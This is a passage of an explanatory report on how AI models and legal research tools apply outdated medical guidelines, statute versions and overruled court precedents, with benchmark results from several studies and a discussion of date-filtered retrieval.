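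The treatment example concerns a thyroid cancer that surgeons can't fully remove and that is growing into nearby organs. The NCCN's 2024 guideline had no explicit instruction to treat such patients immediately, so a doctor might first have ordered a scan to see whether the tumour absorbed radioactive iodine. The 2025 version added that immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment may be best. The scan is still part of the guideline, but it shouldn't automatically delay treatment while the tumour grows towards the windpipe. A model could recognise this revision and still get it wrong, for instance by concluding that nobody needs the scan any more.

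In the last example, the European Association of Urology recommended in 2024 that doctors consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some advanced bladder cancers, noting that tumours had responded in 27% of patients. The US approval for this use was later withdrawn, and the association removed its recommendation in 2025. The 27% figure is still accurate for the earlier trial, so a model could cite it and make a discontinued recommendation sound well supported.

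### When official bodies disagree

ChronoEvo and the cancer study both assume that someone knows which guideline is current. That is true when an organisation replaces its own document, but in the United States the federal government and the main association of paediatricians give different advice on childhood vaccines, for example on hepatitis B.

On 5 December 2025, the committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B dose at birth for every baby, according to Motherly's *CDC advisers end universal Hepatitis B vaccine birth-dose policy*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC, still describes the vaccine as safe and effective for infants at risk. If the mother tests negative, it says parents and doctors should weigh the vaccine's benefits, its risks and the risk of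 infection, then decide whether and when to start. In early 2026, the CDC reduced the number of recommended childhood immunisations from 17 to 11, as CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment* reports.

In *What is the AAP recommendation around hepatitis B immunization?*, the American Academy of Pediatrics kept its advice that every newborn should have the first dose of hepatitis B vaccine within 24 hours of birth and two more doses by 18 months. Its president argued that neither the evidence on the vaccine nor children's risk of infection had changed. Hep Free NYC (2026) lists the American Medical Association and the World Health Organization among other bodies that still recommend the vaccine for all children.

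The courts then made the federal position uncertain. In March 2026, a federal judge put the schedule changes on hold in a case brought by the Academy and others, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The government appealed. Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule* reports that by early June, President Trump had signed an order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and asking parents and doctors to space them out.

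Suppose a model learned the 2025 schedule and gave it to a parent in each of these months. In February 2026, that answer would have been out of date by the CDC's standard but, at least for hepatitis B, current by the Academy's. In late March, with the changes on hold, it would arguably have been current by the federal standard again. An as-of date alone can't settle which answer is right, because both bodies' advice applies on the same day. The question also needs to name the body, and if it doesn't, the safest answer gives both positions with their dates. An instruction to prefer the newest document, like the one that helped Qwen3-4B a little, would favour whichever body had published last.

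The guidance some assistants give depends on which sources they use. In September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot described as answering "only from official government sources". Gounder asked it 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other subjects, and found a mixture of right and wrong answers (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). Its health answers cite the CDC and other federal agencies. *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026) reports that many paediatricians say they can no longer send families to the CDC for vaccine advice, and that some have started to write their own. A parent who asks both the chatbot and the family's doctor may therefore get two different vaccine schedules, each backed by an official body.

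## German statutes amended after the training cutoff

Since 1 January 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code has allowed tenants to object to a notice to leave in "text form", a readable declaration on a durable medium that names the sender. An email is enough. Until the end of 2024, the section required the objection in writing, which meant a letter signed by hand. If a landlord gives notice on 10 February 2025 and the tenant emails an objection on 20 February explaining the hardship of not finding another home, the landlord can't reject it for lacking a handwritten signature.

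*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) uses this invented tenant's case and 311 others to test whether language models apply the right version of a statute. Only one version of section 574b applies to the email, whereas American vaccine advice can have two current versions on the same day. The change to the section is well documented, for example by the German tenants' association (Deutscher Mieterbund, 2025) and the legal publisher Haufe.

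A tenant who follows the old rule loses little, since a signed letter is still valid. But a tenant who has already objected by email could believe the landlord's claim that the email is invalid and give up a valid objection.

### A law published before it took effect

The change to section 574b is part of a long act to reduce bureaucracy. Parliament adopted the act on 26 September 2024 (Bundesrat, *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz*, 2024), and the official text appeared on 29 October (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Viertes Bürokratieentlastungsgesetz*, 2024).

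Prior and colleagues set their cutoff at 1 November 2024 and looked for amendments that took effect later. The act was already public three days before the cutoff, though not yet in force, so a wrong answer about the tenant's email could mean either that the model never saw the new rule or that it saw the rule too rarely.

### Three groups of questions

Germany has no official, machine-readable database of earlier versions of its statutes, so the researchers used buzer.de, a private website that records each version and its dates. They drew on six statutes, including the Civil Code, the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Income Tax Act. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 697 questions with answers, and two senior law students and a lawyer kept 312. The reviewers rejected questions for reasons such as a legal error in the answer or the same result under both versions of the law.

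| Group | Questions | Law needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment | 115 | The new version | The tenant's email |
| Earlier law | 113 | The old version of one section | A blood sample in 2017 |
| Earlier law, several sections | 84 | At least one old version, combined with other sections | An auditor's mistake in 2020 |

The second example is set on 3 March 2017. A police officer stops a driver who smells of alcohol and orders a blood sample without asking a judge, although one is available. This was unlawful, because the police needed a judge's order unless waiting for one would endanger the investigation. An exception for certain traffic offences took effect on 24 August 2017, so the officer could now lawfully give the same order.

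The old rule still applies to the driver's case because of non-retroactivity, the principle that the law in force at the time of an event generally governs it. Without this principle, parliament could make an unlawful search lawful years later.

The auditor's case also requires a calculation. An auditor negligently causes a company a loss of €1.2 million in March 2020, when the law capped liability at €1 million. The cap for such companies is now €1.5 million, so a model that applies current law would calculate damages of €1.2 million instead of €1 million.

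### Right outcomes without the right law

Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers. It compared each one with the reference answer and gave a score from 0 to 1 for the outcome, the reasoning, the legal basis and the version of the law. The table shows how often two models received full marks on the 115 questions about recent amendments, and how often they refused to answer:

| Model | Help | Outcome | Reasoning | Version | Refusals |
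|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | None | 40.00% | 0.00% | 13.91% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Web search | 46.96% | 3.48% | 16.52% | 0 |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Dated retrieval | 83.48% | 49.57% | 74.78% | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | None | 24.35% | 0.00% | 5.22% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Web search | 63.48% | 17.39% | 55.65% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Dated retrieval | 86.96% | 51.30% | 70.43% | 0 |

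Without help, ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome in 46 cases but received full marks for applying the right version of the statute in only 16. In at least 30 cases, it got the outcome right without fully applying the right version. Many of the questions ask whether something was valid or lawful, and random guessing would get about half of those right.

If every question were of that kind, 40% would be worse than chance. A model trained only on the old law could easily do worse than chance, because the reviewers had removed questions on which the old and new law agree. The zero for reasoning overstates the failure because it counts only answers that got full marks, and ChatGPT-5.1's average score for reasoning was about 0.2.

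Dated retrieval roughly doubled ChatGPT-5.1's correct outcomes and more than tripled Claude's. Even so, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning, which a lawyer needs to argue a case.

### Refusals and the prompt

Claude Sonnet 3.7's low score without help comes partly from its 22 refusals. It reached the right outcome in 28 (30%) of the 93 cases it answered. The prompt instructed the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to return a fixed sentence if the information was insufficient. The condition without help included no legal texts, so a model that followed this instruction literally would have refused every question.

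Prior and colleagues note that the models mostly applied the old rules with confidence and seldom signalled uncertainty. A refusal scores no better than a wrong answer in this test, but it is safer for a tenant.

ChatGPT-5.2, which was given the two sets of questions about earlier law, refused mostly when it had documents. On the 84 questions that involve several sections, it refused three times without help and 20 times with dated retrieval. In the latter case, it reached the right outcome on 48 questions, which is 57.14% of the total and 75% of those it attempted. If the search had missed a necessary section, the model was following the prompt by refusing.

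### Dated retrieval, step by step

Dated retrieval is retrieval-augmented generation with a filter for time. For the tenant's question, the system works as follows:

1. A fixed text pattern finds the as-of date in the question, here in February 2025.
2. The system discards every version of a section that was not in force on that date, including the old section 574b.
3. The model names the statute that applies, the Civil Code.
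4. The system converts the question and the remaining passages of that statute into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and selects the six passages closest to the question.
5. It adds the full sections that contain those passages to the prompt.
6. The model answers.

For an as-of date *d*, the filter keeps a version *v* only if

start(*v*) ≤ *d* < end(*v*),

where end(*v*) is the day the next version takes effect. The search then ranks what is left by the cosine of the angle between the question's vector **q** and the passage's vector **p**:

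cos(**q**, **p**) = **q** · **p** / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖).

The old and new sentences in section 574b would score almost the same, so the system applies the filter before it searches.

Prior and colleagues also tried having the model pick sections from the statute's table of contents. On the recent amendments, this worked about as well as the vector search. When they removed the date filter for a subset of the questions, accuracy fell substantially, though they give no figures.

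The filter excludes all the wrong versions, yet the models received full marks for getting the version right in only 70% to 75% of cases. Some searches probably missed the right section or targeted the wrong statute. Prior and colleagues don't report how often the search succeeded.

A French test separates these problems more clearly. Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, asked 11 models 209 questions about tax rates, thresholds and similar figures at past dates. The standard corporate tax rate, for example, was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020 and 26.5% in 2021, and has been 25% since 2022. All these rates appear in successive versions of the same statutory article.

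| What the model received | Right article and figure, average of 11 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0% |
| The right article in its current version | 2.7% |
| The right article in the version for the date | 99.1% |
| Five articles found by search, each in the version for the date | 98.3% |

The second and third rows differ only in the version, so the version alone explains the difference in scores. The two low scores, however, are low largely because of how the questions were chosen. Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model had failed in four attempts without documents, and for 208 of the 209, the current text doesn't contain the right figure. The table shows how well dated retrieval works on such questions, but not how often an ordinary tax question gets an outdated answer.

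The French system searches first, then chooses the version. It found the right articles almost every time, partly because most questions give the article's number. Its near-perfect score also reflects an easier task, since a model only has to copy a figure from the text, while the German questions require a legal conclusion.

### Why web search favours recent law

On the questions about earlier law, Prior and colleagues tested three newer models. The table gives the share of right outcomes:

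| Model | Questions | No help | Web search | Dated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | One section | 49.56% | 46.90% | 72.57% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Several sections | 42.86% | 39.29% | 57.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | One section | 35.40% | 63.72% | 78.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Several sections | 26.19% | 64.29% | 73.81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | One section | 37.17% | 39.82% | 50.44% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Several sections | 27.38% | 29.76% | 39.29% |

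Web search helped Claude a great deal, DeepSeek slightly and ChatGPT not at all. DeepSeek had no search tool of its own. A script ran a Google search for it and pasted in short extracts, which may explain part of its poor result.

Search engines tend to rank recent pages highly, and most pages about a statute describe the current law. Language models that re-rank search results can add to this bias toward recent pages. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment by Fang and others, who added invented publication dates to passages and found that models ranked those with later dates higher, although the text was unchanged.

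Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, found that search agents rarely include a date in their queries, so they often don't search for older law. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model to include dates, and gave it a collection of 16 Chinese statutes in which every article is labelled with the dates when it was valid. It beat the other systems by 57.7% to 80.3% on their measure of consistency with the date. Some of that lead may come from the collection rather than the training.

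Prior and colleagues looked for a preference for recent law by splitting the questions about earlier law at 30 October 2014. With web search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 higher on the later cases. Without web search, or with dated retrieval, the difference was small and not statistically significant. All of these questions need a superseded rule, so the result shows that older rules are harder to find online. It is weaker evidence that the models prefer new law, and Prior and colleagues call their evidence for this bias mixed.

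### Checking the automated judge

All the German scores depend on Gemini 3 Flash's grading. To check that grading, a legal expert independently graded 192 answers to 48 of the questions. The two graders' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.751, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was highest for the outcome (0.860) and lowest for the legal basis (0.549), where graders have more room to differ about which provisions an answer needs.

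The judge and the expert agreed less often on answers written without help or with web search than on those written with dated retrieval, so the low scores are less certain. Still, their grades differed by only 0.123 points on average, far too little to explain Claude Sonnet 3.7's rise from 24% to 87%.

Cymbler and colleagues object to automated judges for this kind of test because a judge trained mostly on current law might accept an answer with the current figure, which matches its training data. They instead scored the French answers with fixed rules that check for the article number and the exact value. The objection is weaker for the German study, whose judge had a reference answer based on the right version of the law.

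### Choosing the date

Dated retrieval needs an as-of date, and all the German questions about earlier law contain one. Real questions often contain no date or several. Suppose the landlord had given notice in December 2024 and the tenant had objected by email in January 2025. The reference answer applies the law in force when the tenant objected, so the January date would determine which rule applies. A text pattern that picks the first date would retrieve the old rule.

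Knowing when an amendment took effect is sometimes not enough to tell which rule applies. The act that changed section 574b also relaxed the form requirement for long commercial leases, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that leases signed before 2025 stayed under the written-form rule until 1 January 2026. In mid-2025, two neighbouring shops could therefore have leases under different rules. By contrast, the act also cut the time that businesses must keep invoices for VAT purposes from ten years to eight, and for most businesses the shorter period covers every invoice whose old period was still running at the end of 2024, including those from 2018.

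These are transitional rules, and they may be in a different statute from the rule they modify. For example, the transitional rule for the Commercial Code's new retention periods is in that code's introductory act. A system that picks one statute and searches only there, as in step 3, could easily miss it.

### Two tests of Chinese law

Two studies of Chinese law distinguish between knowing when a statute applied and deciding which version governs a case. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mostly tested the first. One question was which version of China's Arbitration Law was in force on 2 March 1998 (the original). Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the eight models, got 60.62% of 452 such questions right with extended reasoning. GPT-5.4 got 59.96% without it and 58.63% with it.

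The models usually named the right statute, and on average 85.2% of their errors were in the label that identifies the amendment. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4's most common error was leaving out a required label, which counts as naming the original version under the test's rules. With extended reasoning, it left out labels less often but invented them more often. GPT-5.4 was 98% accurate at counting the days between two events in a case, so dates as such were not the difficulty.

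Extended reasoning did help when the question named a version of a statute and asked only whether it was in force on a given day. GPT-5.4's score on those questions rose from 66.88% to 90.83%. A model may be able to check a proposed version even if it can't name the right one itself.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested how models decide which law governs a case. China's Civil Code replaced a group of older statutes in 2021. Courts still apply the old ones to many earlier events, such as a guarantee that someone gave in 2016 and that led to a lawsuit in 2023. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the old statutes and half the new code. They gave the models the facts and the plaintiff's claims but not the court's reasoning, and compared the law each model chose with the law the court had cited:

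score = (provisions with the right version) / (provisions that the court or the model named).

If a court applied the old Contract Law and the old Property Law, a model that chose the old Contract Law but the new code's property rules would score one half.

All nine models scored above 70% on samples of the new-law cases and below 25% on the old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the errors came from applying the new code where the old law governed. Models have made a similar error in medicine, answering questions about a past year with the current guideline.

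Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the old law or the new code, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. They also scored above 80% on 16 questions about the rules for choosing between the two. Although guessing would score 50% on these two-option tests, and recognising a provision is easier than recalling it, the models clearly had knowledge they didn't use.

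Huang and colleagues then added a weak or a strong hint to the prompt. The weak hint was a reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applies retroactively. The strong hint also summarised the rules.

| Model | New-law cases, no hint | Old-law cases, no hint | Old-law cases, weak hint | Old-law cases, strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 9.2% | 39.4% | 43.6% |
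| GLM-4.7 | 78.7% | 8.0% | 33.7% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-80B | 79.8% | 2.8% | 38.6% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73.0% | 14.8% | 33.0% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 1.4% | 11.3% | 15.6% |

A reminder with no legal content produced most of the gain. The researchers also measured how uncertain four open models were about their next word when discussing versions of the law. With a hint, both uncertainty and accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that a hint leads the model to reconsider a choice it would otherwise treat as settled.

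The hints were tested only on old-law cases, so a hint might also push models towards the old law where the new code applies. Results for newer models suggest this risk is real. Without a hint or extended reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12.4% on old-law cases and 78.8% on new-law cases. With a little reasoning, its old-law score rose to 40.6%, but its new-law score fell to 68.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 30% on old-law cases and 70% on new-law cases, depending on the reasoning setting. The gap between old-law and new-law scores has narrowed but remains large.

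The rules for the Chinese cases also have exceptions. Courts can apply the new code to earlier events when it protects the parties' rights better or fills a gap in the old law. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that filtering by date alone can't settle these cases. The model first has to work out which event matters legally, then check whether an exception applies.

### What a record of replaced documents can certify

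The date filter also depends on a complete record of amendments. If buzer.de had missed the amendment to section 574b, the old version would have no end date, and the filter would accept it as current law.

A record that lists a document as replaced is good evidence that it was. When the record lists no replacement, there may have been none, or whoever keeps the record may have missed it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether models treat these two situations differently. They used RFCs, the internet's technical standards, because the publisher keeps an exact list of which standard replaced which.

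They took 48 replacements and wrote an answer for each that wrongly cited the old standard. Four models had to review the answers, with the titles, dates and summaries of both standards in front of them. With a correct record as well, the models caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors, but so would a simple lookup in the record. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught:

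| Model | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the incomplete record than with none. They usually approved the wrong answer without comment. The statement "no replacement recorded" was true, but it misled them almost as much as "in force" did. Relying on an official-looking record is reasonable when nothing suggests that it has gaps, so the lack of a warning is partly to blame.

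After a warning, three models again caught most of the errors they had stopped catching, but the warning also brought back false alarms. The test included 48 standards that a later one had updated but not replaced, so citing them was correct. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to none of these when it relied on the record and to eight after the warning. The warning seems to have made the models rely on the texts again without helping them weigh the texts against the record.

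Shah and colleagues tested only the replacement of whole documents, which is simpler than most changes to statutes. The act of 2024 changed the required form in one sentence of section 574b of the Civil Code. A record that tracks whole statutes would miss this change, because it would list the code as in force both before and after. The record has to track each section, with the dates of every version.

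Building such a record automatically is difficult. Shah and colleagues cite a 2025 study, also led by Prior, in which language models had to merge amendments into the text of a statute. The models got 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments exactly right. Shah and colleagues had similar trouble when they used an AI system to extract 186 changes from Indian rules on rooftop solar power. Human reviewers checked a random sample of 34 and found that five were not changes at all. Shah and colleagues had also used AI to build the answer key for that part of the study, and it failed their quality checks, so they drew no conclusions from the scores.

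## Overruled court decisions in legal research

When a parliament amends a statute, the old wording gets an end date, and retrieval by date can filter it out. A court decision keeps its wording even after a later decision overrules it. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a state may not place an "undue burden" on a woman's access to abortion before the fetus can survive outside the womb. In June 2022, the court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. Judges now apply rational basis review, under which an abortion law stands if the legislature could reasonably have thought it served a legitimate purpose. Within two years of *Dobbs*, researchers asked commercial legal research tools about the standard, and two of the tools gave the undue burden standard from *Casey*.

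### What overruling does to a precedent

In the United States and other common-law countries, a court has to follow the earlier decisions, or precedents, of the courts above it. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) defines overruling as a later court's declaration that courts should no longer follow a decision as binding precedent. In a reversal, a higher court changes the result of the same case on appeal. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. A court can also distinguish a precedent by finding the facts too different for it to apply, which leaves the precedent in force.

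Only a court with enough authority can overrule a precedent, and the order of the decisions matters. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) formalizes these rules. Suppose a court in 2015 decides against a 1990 precedent that bound it. The 2015 decision is then *per incuriam* (made in disregard of binding law), and later courts need not follow it. But if a higher court had already overruled the 1990 precedent in 2010, the 2015 court was free to depart from it, and its decision can bind later courts. A lawyer checking whether the 2015 decision is good law may therefore need to check the history of the 1990 precedent too.

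A later decision can also overrule only part of an earlier one. *Roe v. Wade* (1973) held that states could not ban abortion before viability, and it set separate rules for each trimester of pregnancy. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) kept the viability rule and discarded the trimester rules. Until *Roe* was fully overruled in 2022, no single label would have been right for the whole decision.

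The as-of date also works differently for court decisions. German courts generally apply the statute in force when the events happened, but American courts usually apply a new precedent to every pending case, even if the events came earlier. A lawyer defending a 2019 abortion law in court in 2023 therefore needed *Dobbs*, while *Casey* is still the precedent for checking whether a judge decided correctly in 2019.

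### How a citator works

The main American citators are Shepard's from LexisNexis, KeyCite from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw, and BCite from Bloomberg Law. Their editors read new decisions and record how each one treats earlier cases (Demir and Canbaz, *Validate Your Authority*, 2026). The services display the results as coloured flags. A red flag in KeyCite means that a case is no longer good law on at least one point, and the lawyer has to read further to find out which.

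Two earlier comparisons, by Taylor and by Hellyer, found that commercial citators also missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. Demir and Canbaz used Hellyer's corrected labels to test whether language models could label treatments in place of the citators' editors. Each of their 239 examples pairs a later decision with an earlier one that it cites. The model read the paragraphs about the earlier case and chose one of five labels, from "invalidated" to "neutral".

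Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 79.1% correct. But a model that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because that label was acceptable for 156 of the examples. Gemini found 21 of the 30 invalidated cases and wrongly labeled about four others as invalidated. A lawyer could hardly rely on a citator that missed nearly a third of them. The test also supplied the relevant paragraphs, which an editor would have to find.

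### *Casey* in commercial research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) reports the first systematic test of AI research tools for lawyers, run by researchers at Stanford and Yale. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before testing, so that they could not favour questions the tools had failed. Seventy concerned differences between jurisdictions, overturned cases or new developments. Between March and May 2024, the researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches only articles by the company's own lawyers. All three tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers graded the answers by hand.

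The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers both outdated and fabricated answers, so the hallucination rates don't measure either one separately.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination | Hallucinations that involve inapplicable authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 38% |
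| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 23% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 34% |

"Inapplicable authority" includes overruled cases, cases from the wrong court or jurisdiction, and the wrong statute. Multiplying the last two columns gives its share of all answers, which is 6% to 8% for each tool. Overruled cases make up an unknown part of that share. It may also leave out some outdated answers, because the researchers could have classed them as reasoning errors.

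In a trial run before the registered questions, Lexis+ AI gave the undue burden test as current law. The table does not include that answer. It cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned and that had a positive Shepard's signal, but it relied on that case's description of *Casey*. A lawyer who checked the citation would have found a valid case and might have stopped there.

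Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake in the main test, when the researchers asked, "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" It answered that the standard applies to state rules on abortion before viability. All three articles that it cited discuss the overruling of *Roe* and *Casey*, and one mentions the overturning of *Roe* in its title. The retrieved documents therefore included the information that the cases had been overruled, though the tool does not show which passages the model received. The wording of the question may have made the error more likely, because it implies that the standard still applies. Naming an obsolete library in a programming question had a similar effect.

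In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented the rule from *Arturo D.*, a California case on searching a car for a driver's documents, as good law. The case it cited in support, *People v. Lopez*, is the one that overruled *Arturo D.*

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. In an answer about courts of equity, the wording of one uncited sentence appeared only in the search results below the answer, in a 2003 Missouri appeals decision that the state's supreme court rejected on that issue in 2004. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its text first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that the citator had marked with a red flag. If so, this removed the reference that would have let a lawyer discover the problem but left the outdated rule in the answer.

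Ask Practical Law AI wrote that the law in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas, can bar people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. The researchers marked this answer wrong. The article it cited reported that in 2023 the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on such people possessing guns. The answer would have been right a few months later, because the Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024.

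The tools also handled some changes in the law well. One question was based on a decision made before Congress amended a statute, and Lexis+ AI's answer accounted for the amendment and cited the new section.

### Newer tools

The rates from 2024 are out of date. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study came before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released its CoCounsel in August 2025. Both companies disputed the results at the time. LexisNexis told Legal Dive that its own data suggested a much lower rate, but a legal blog quoted by LLRX objects that the companies have not published their data.

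A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 American legal questions to three specialised tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT in July 2025. When they gave an answer, the tools were 78% to 81% accurate. Their overall scores, which also covered sources and presentation, were 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. The specialised tools generally cited better sources than ChatGPT, except on questions that needed the newest information, where ChatGPT probably benefited from searching the web.

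These figures suggest that the tools have improved, but they don't show how often a tool relies on an overruled case, because Vals AI gives no separate score for that. The test included no product from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. Companies could withdraw before publication, so the results may overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

### Reading an opinion that overrules another

Zhang and colleagues tested the more basic skill of reading an opinion and identifying which earlier case it overrules. They supplied the full opinion every time, so a model could find the answer in the text without recalling it, although it may have remembered some famous cases anyway.

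The researchers used 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases from the Constitution Annotated, an official commentary on the US Constitution. In every pair, a majority of the court had explicitly stated that it was overruling the earlier decision. The opinions had a median length of about 17,600 words. Five models performed three tasks:

1. Name the case or cases that the opinion overruled.
2. Say whether the later case overruled the earlier one (always true).
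3. Say whether the earlier case overruled the later one (always false).

| Model | Named the overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 92.0% |

A model can pass the third task by comparing two dates or by answering "false" to everything, so high scores on it are weak evidence of legal reading ability. The lowest scores in the first column are also a doubtful measure of reading ability, since Qwen3 ranked near the top of a leaderboard for long texts and the required answer format may have caused some of its failures.

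On the second task, the models could also answer "unknown". Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 131 times and wrongly denied the overruling five times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" three times and wrongly denied the overruling 55 times. GPT-5 scored higher, but a lawyer might prefer Gemini's behaviour, since an "unknown", unlike a confident denial, prompts a check.

Results were worse for older opinions, which use different legal language and citation styles. GPT-5 named the right case for 82.5% of opinions since 1954, 53.8% from 1882 to 1953, and 35.3% before 1882. The best accuracy of "around 80%" that Zhang and colleagues mention applies only to the most recent group. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 74.7% to 72.3% and then 64.7%. The oldest group has only 17 cases, so Gemini's last drop could easily be chance.

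The scoring was strict. A model got no credit for naming only one of the two cases that *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled. Other answers were plainly wrong, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a 1925 case as one overruled by a 1914 decision. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But the test left out the harder situations, in which a court undermines a precedent without expressly overruling it.

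### Outdated authority in court filings

Courts have documented many filings with invented cases, but few in which an AI tool supplied real law that was no longer valid. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI errors, which had 1,352 entries by April 2026. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the database lists reliance on overturned cases separately from fabricated cases and false quotations. Among 50 decisions from 4 to 17 November 2025, 38 involved at least one invented case, two involved repealed law, and none was labelled as involving an overruled case.

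One of the two decisions is *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, from the federal court in Colorado. A lawyer's filing contained four invented cases, four misrepresented ones and one reference to repealed law. The court imposed a $3,000 fine and later added $25,000 in costs. The repealed law was one of nine problems, so the penalty can't be attributed to it. The other decision came from a Quebec tribunal and concerned a person without a lawyer, and the database lists no sanction for it.

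The true number is probably higher. An entry normally requires a court to find or imply that someone relied on AI-generated errors. Lawyers cited overruled cases long before chatbots existed, so a judge who sees one may assume ordinary carelessness rather than suspect AI, as they likely would with an invented case.

Research on automatic checking has also focused on invented citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 of the citations. GPT-5.1 produced a hallucinated citation 6.57% of the time. The study counted a citation as hallucinated only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match the reference, so an overruled case such as *Casey* would pass. Liu and colleagues also built a test for automatic citation checkers, but none of its five error types covers real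 cases that have been overruled, so a checker could do well on it and still approve a brief that relies on *Casey*.

People without a lawyer are badly placed to catch such a mistake. Liu and colleagues note that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases, which include the main citators. They account for about 60% of the 1,058 American cases in Charlotin's database as of June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

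A lawyer cannot defend a citation merely by showing that the case exists. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a federal appeals court considered a brief that a lawyer had used CoCounsel to prepare, which cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. In the passage that LLRX reproduces, the court wrote that lawyers must verify both their citations and the propositions they draw from them. *Farris* did not involve an overruled case, but the same duty would apply to one.

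### Why a search returns overruled cases

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters own the leading citators, yet their tools still gave outdated answers in 2024. De Martim (2026), in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, argues that the usual kind of retrieval doesn't suit law because it ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, while the right answer depends on which rule was in force on a given date and which official act brought it into force. De Martim calls the failure to reconstruct the law at a particular date "diachronic blindness".

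The text of *Casey* stayed the same when *Dobbs* overruled it in June 2022, so it matched a question about abortion law as well as before. The database also contains thirty years of opinions that repeat *Casey*'s undue burden test. If the system gives the model the five closest passages, all five may predate *Dobbs*.

A system would have to look up both the retrieved cases and the cases that a retrieved passage relies on in a citator. Dropping only the retrieved cases with a red flag isn't enough, because the old rule can still appear in a case that has no negative flag, as the *Reynolds* citation shows.

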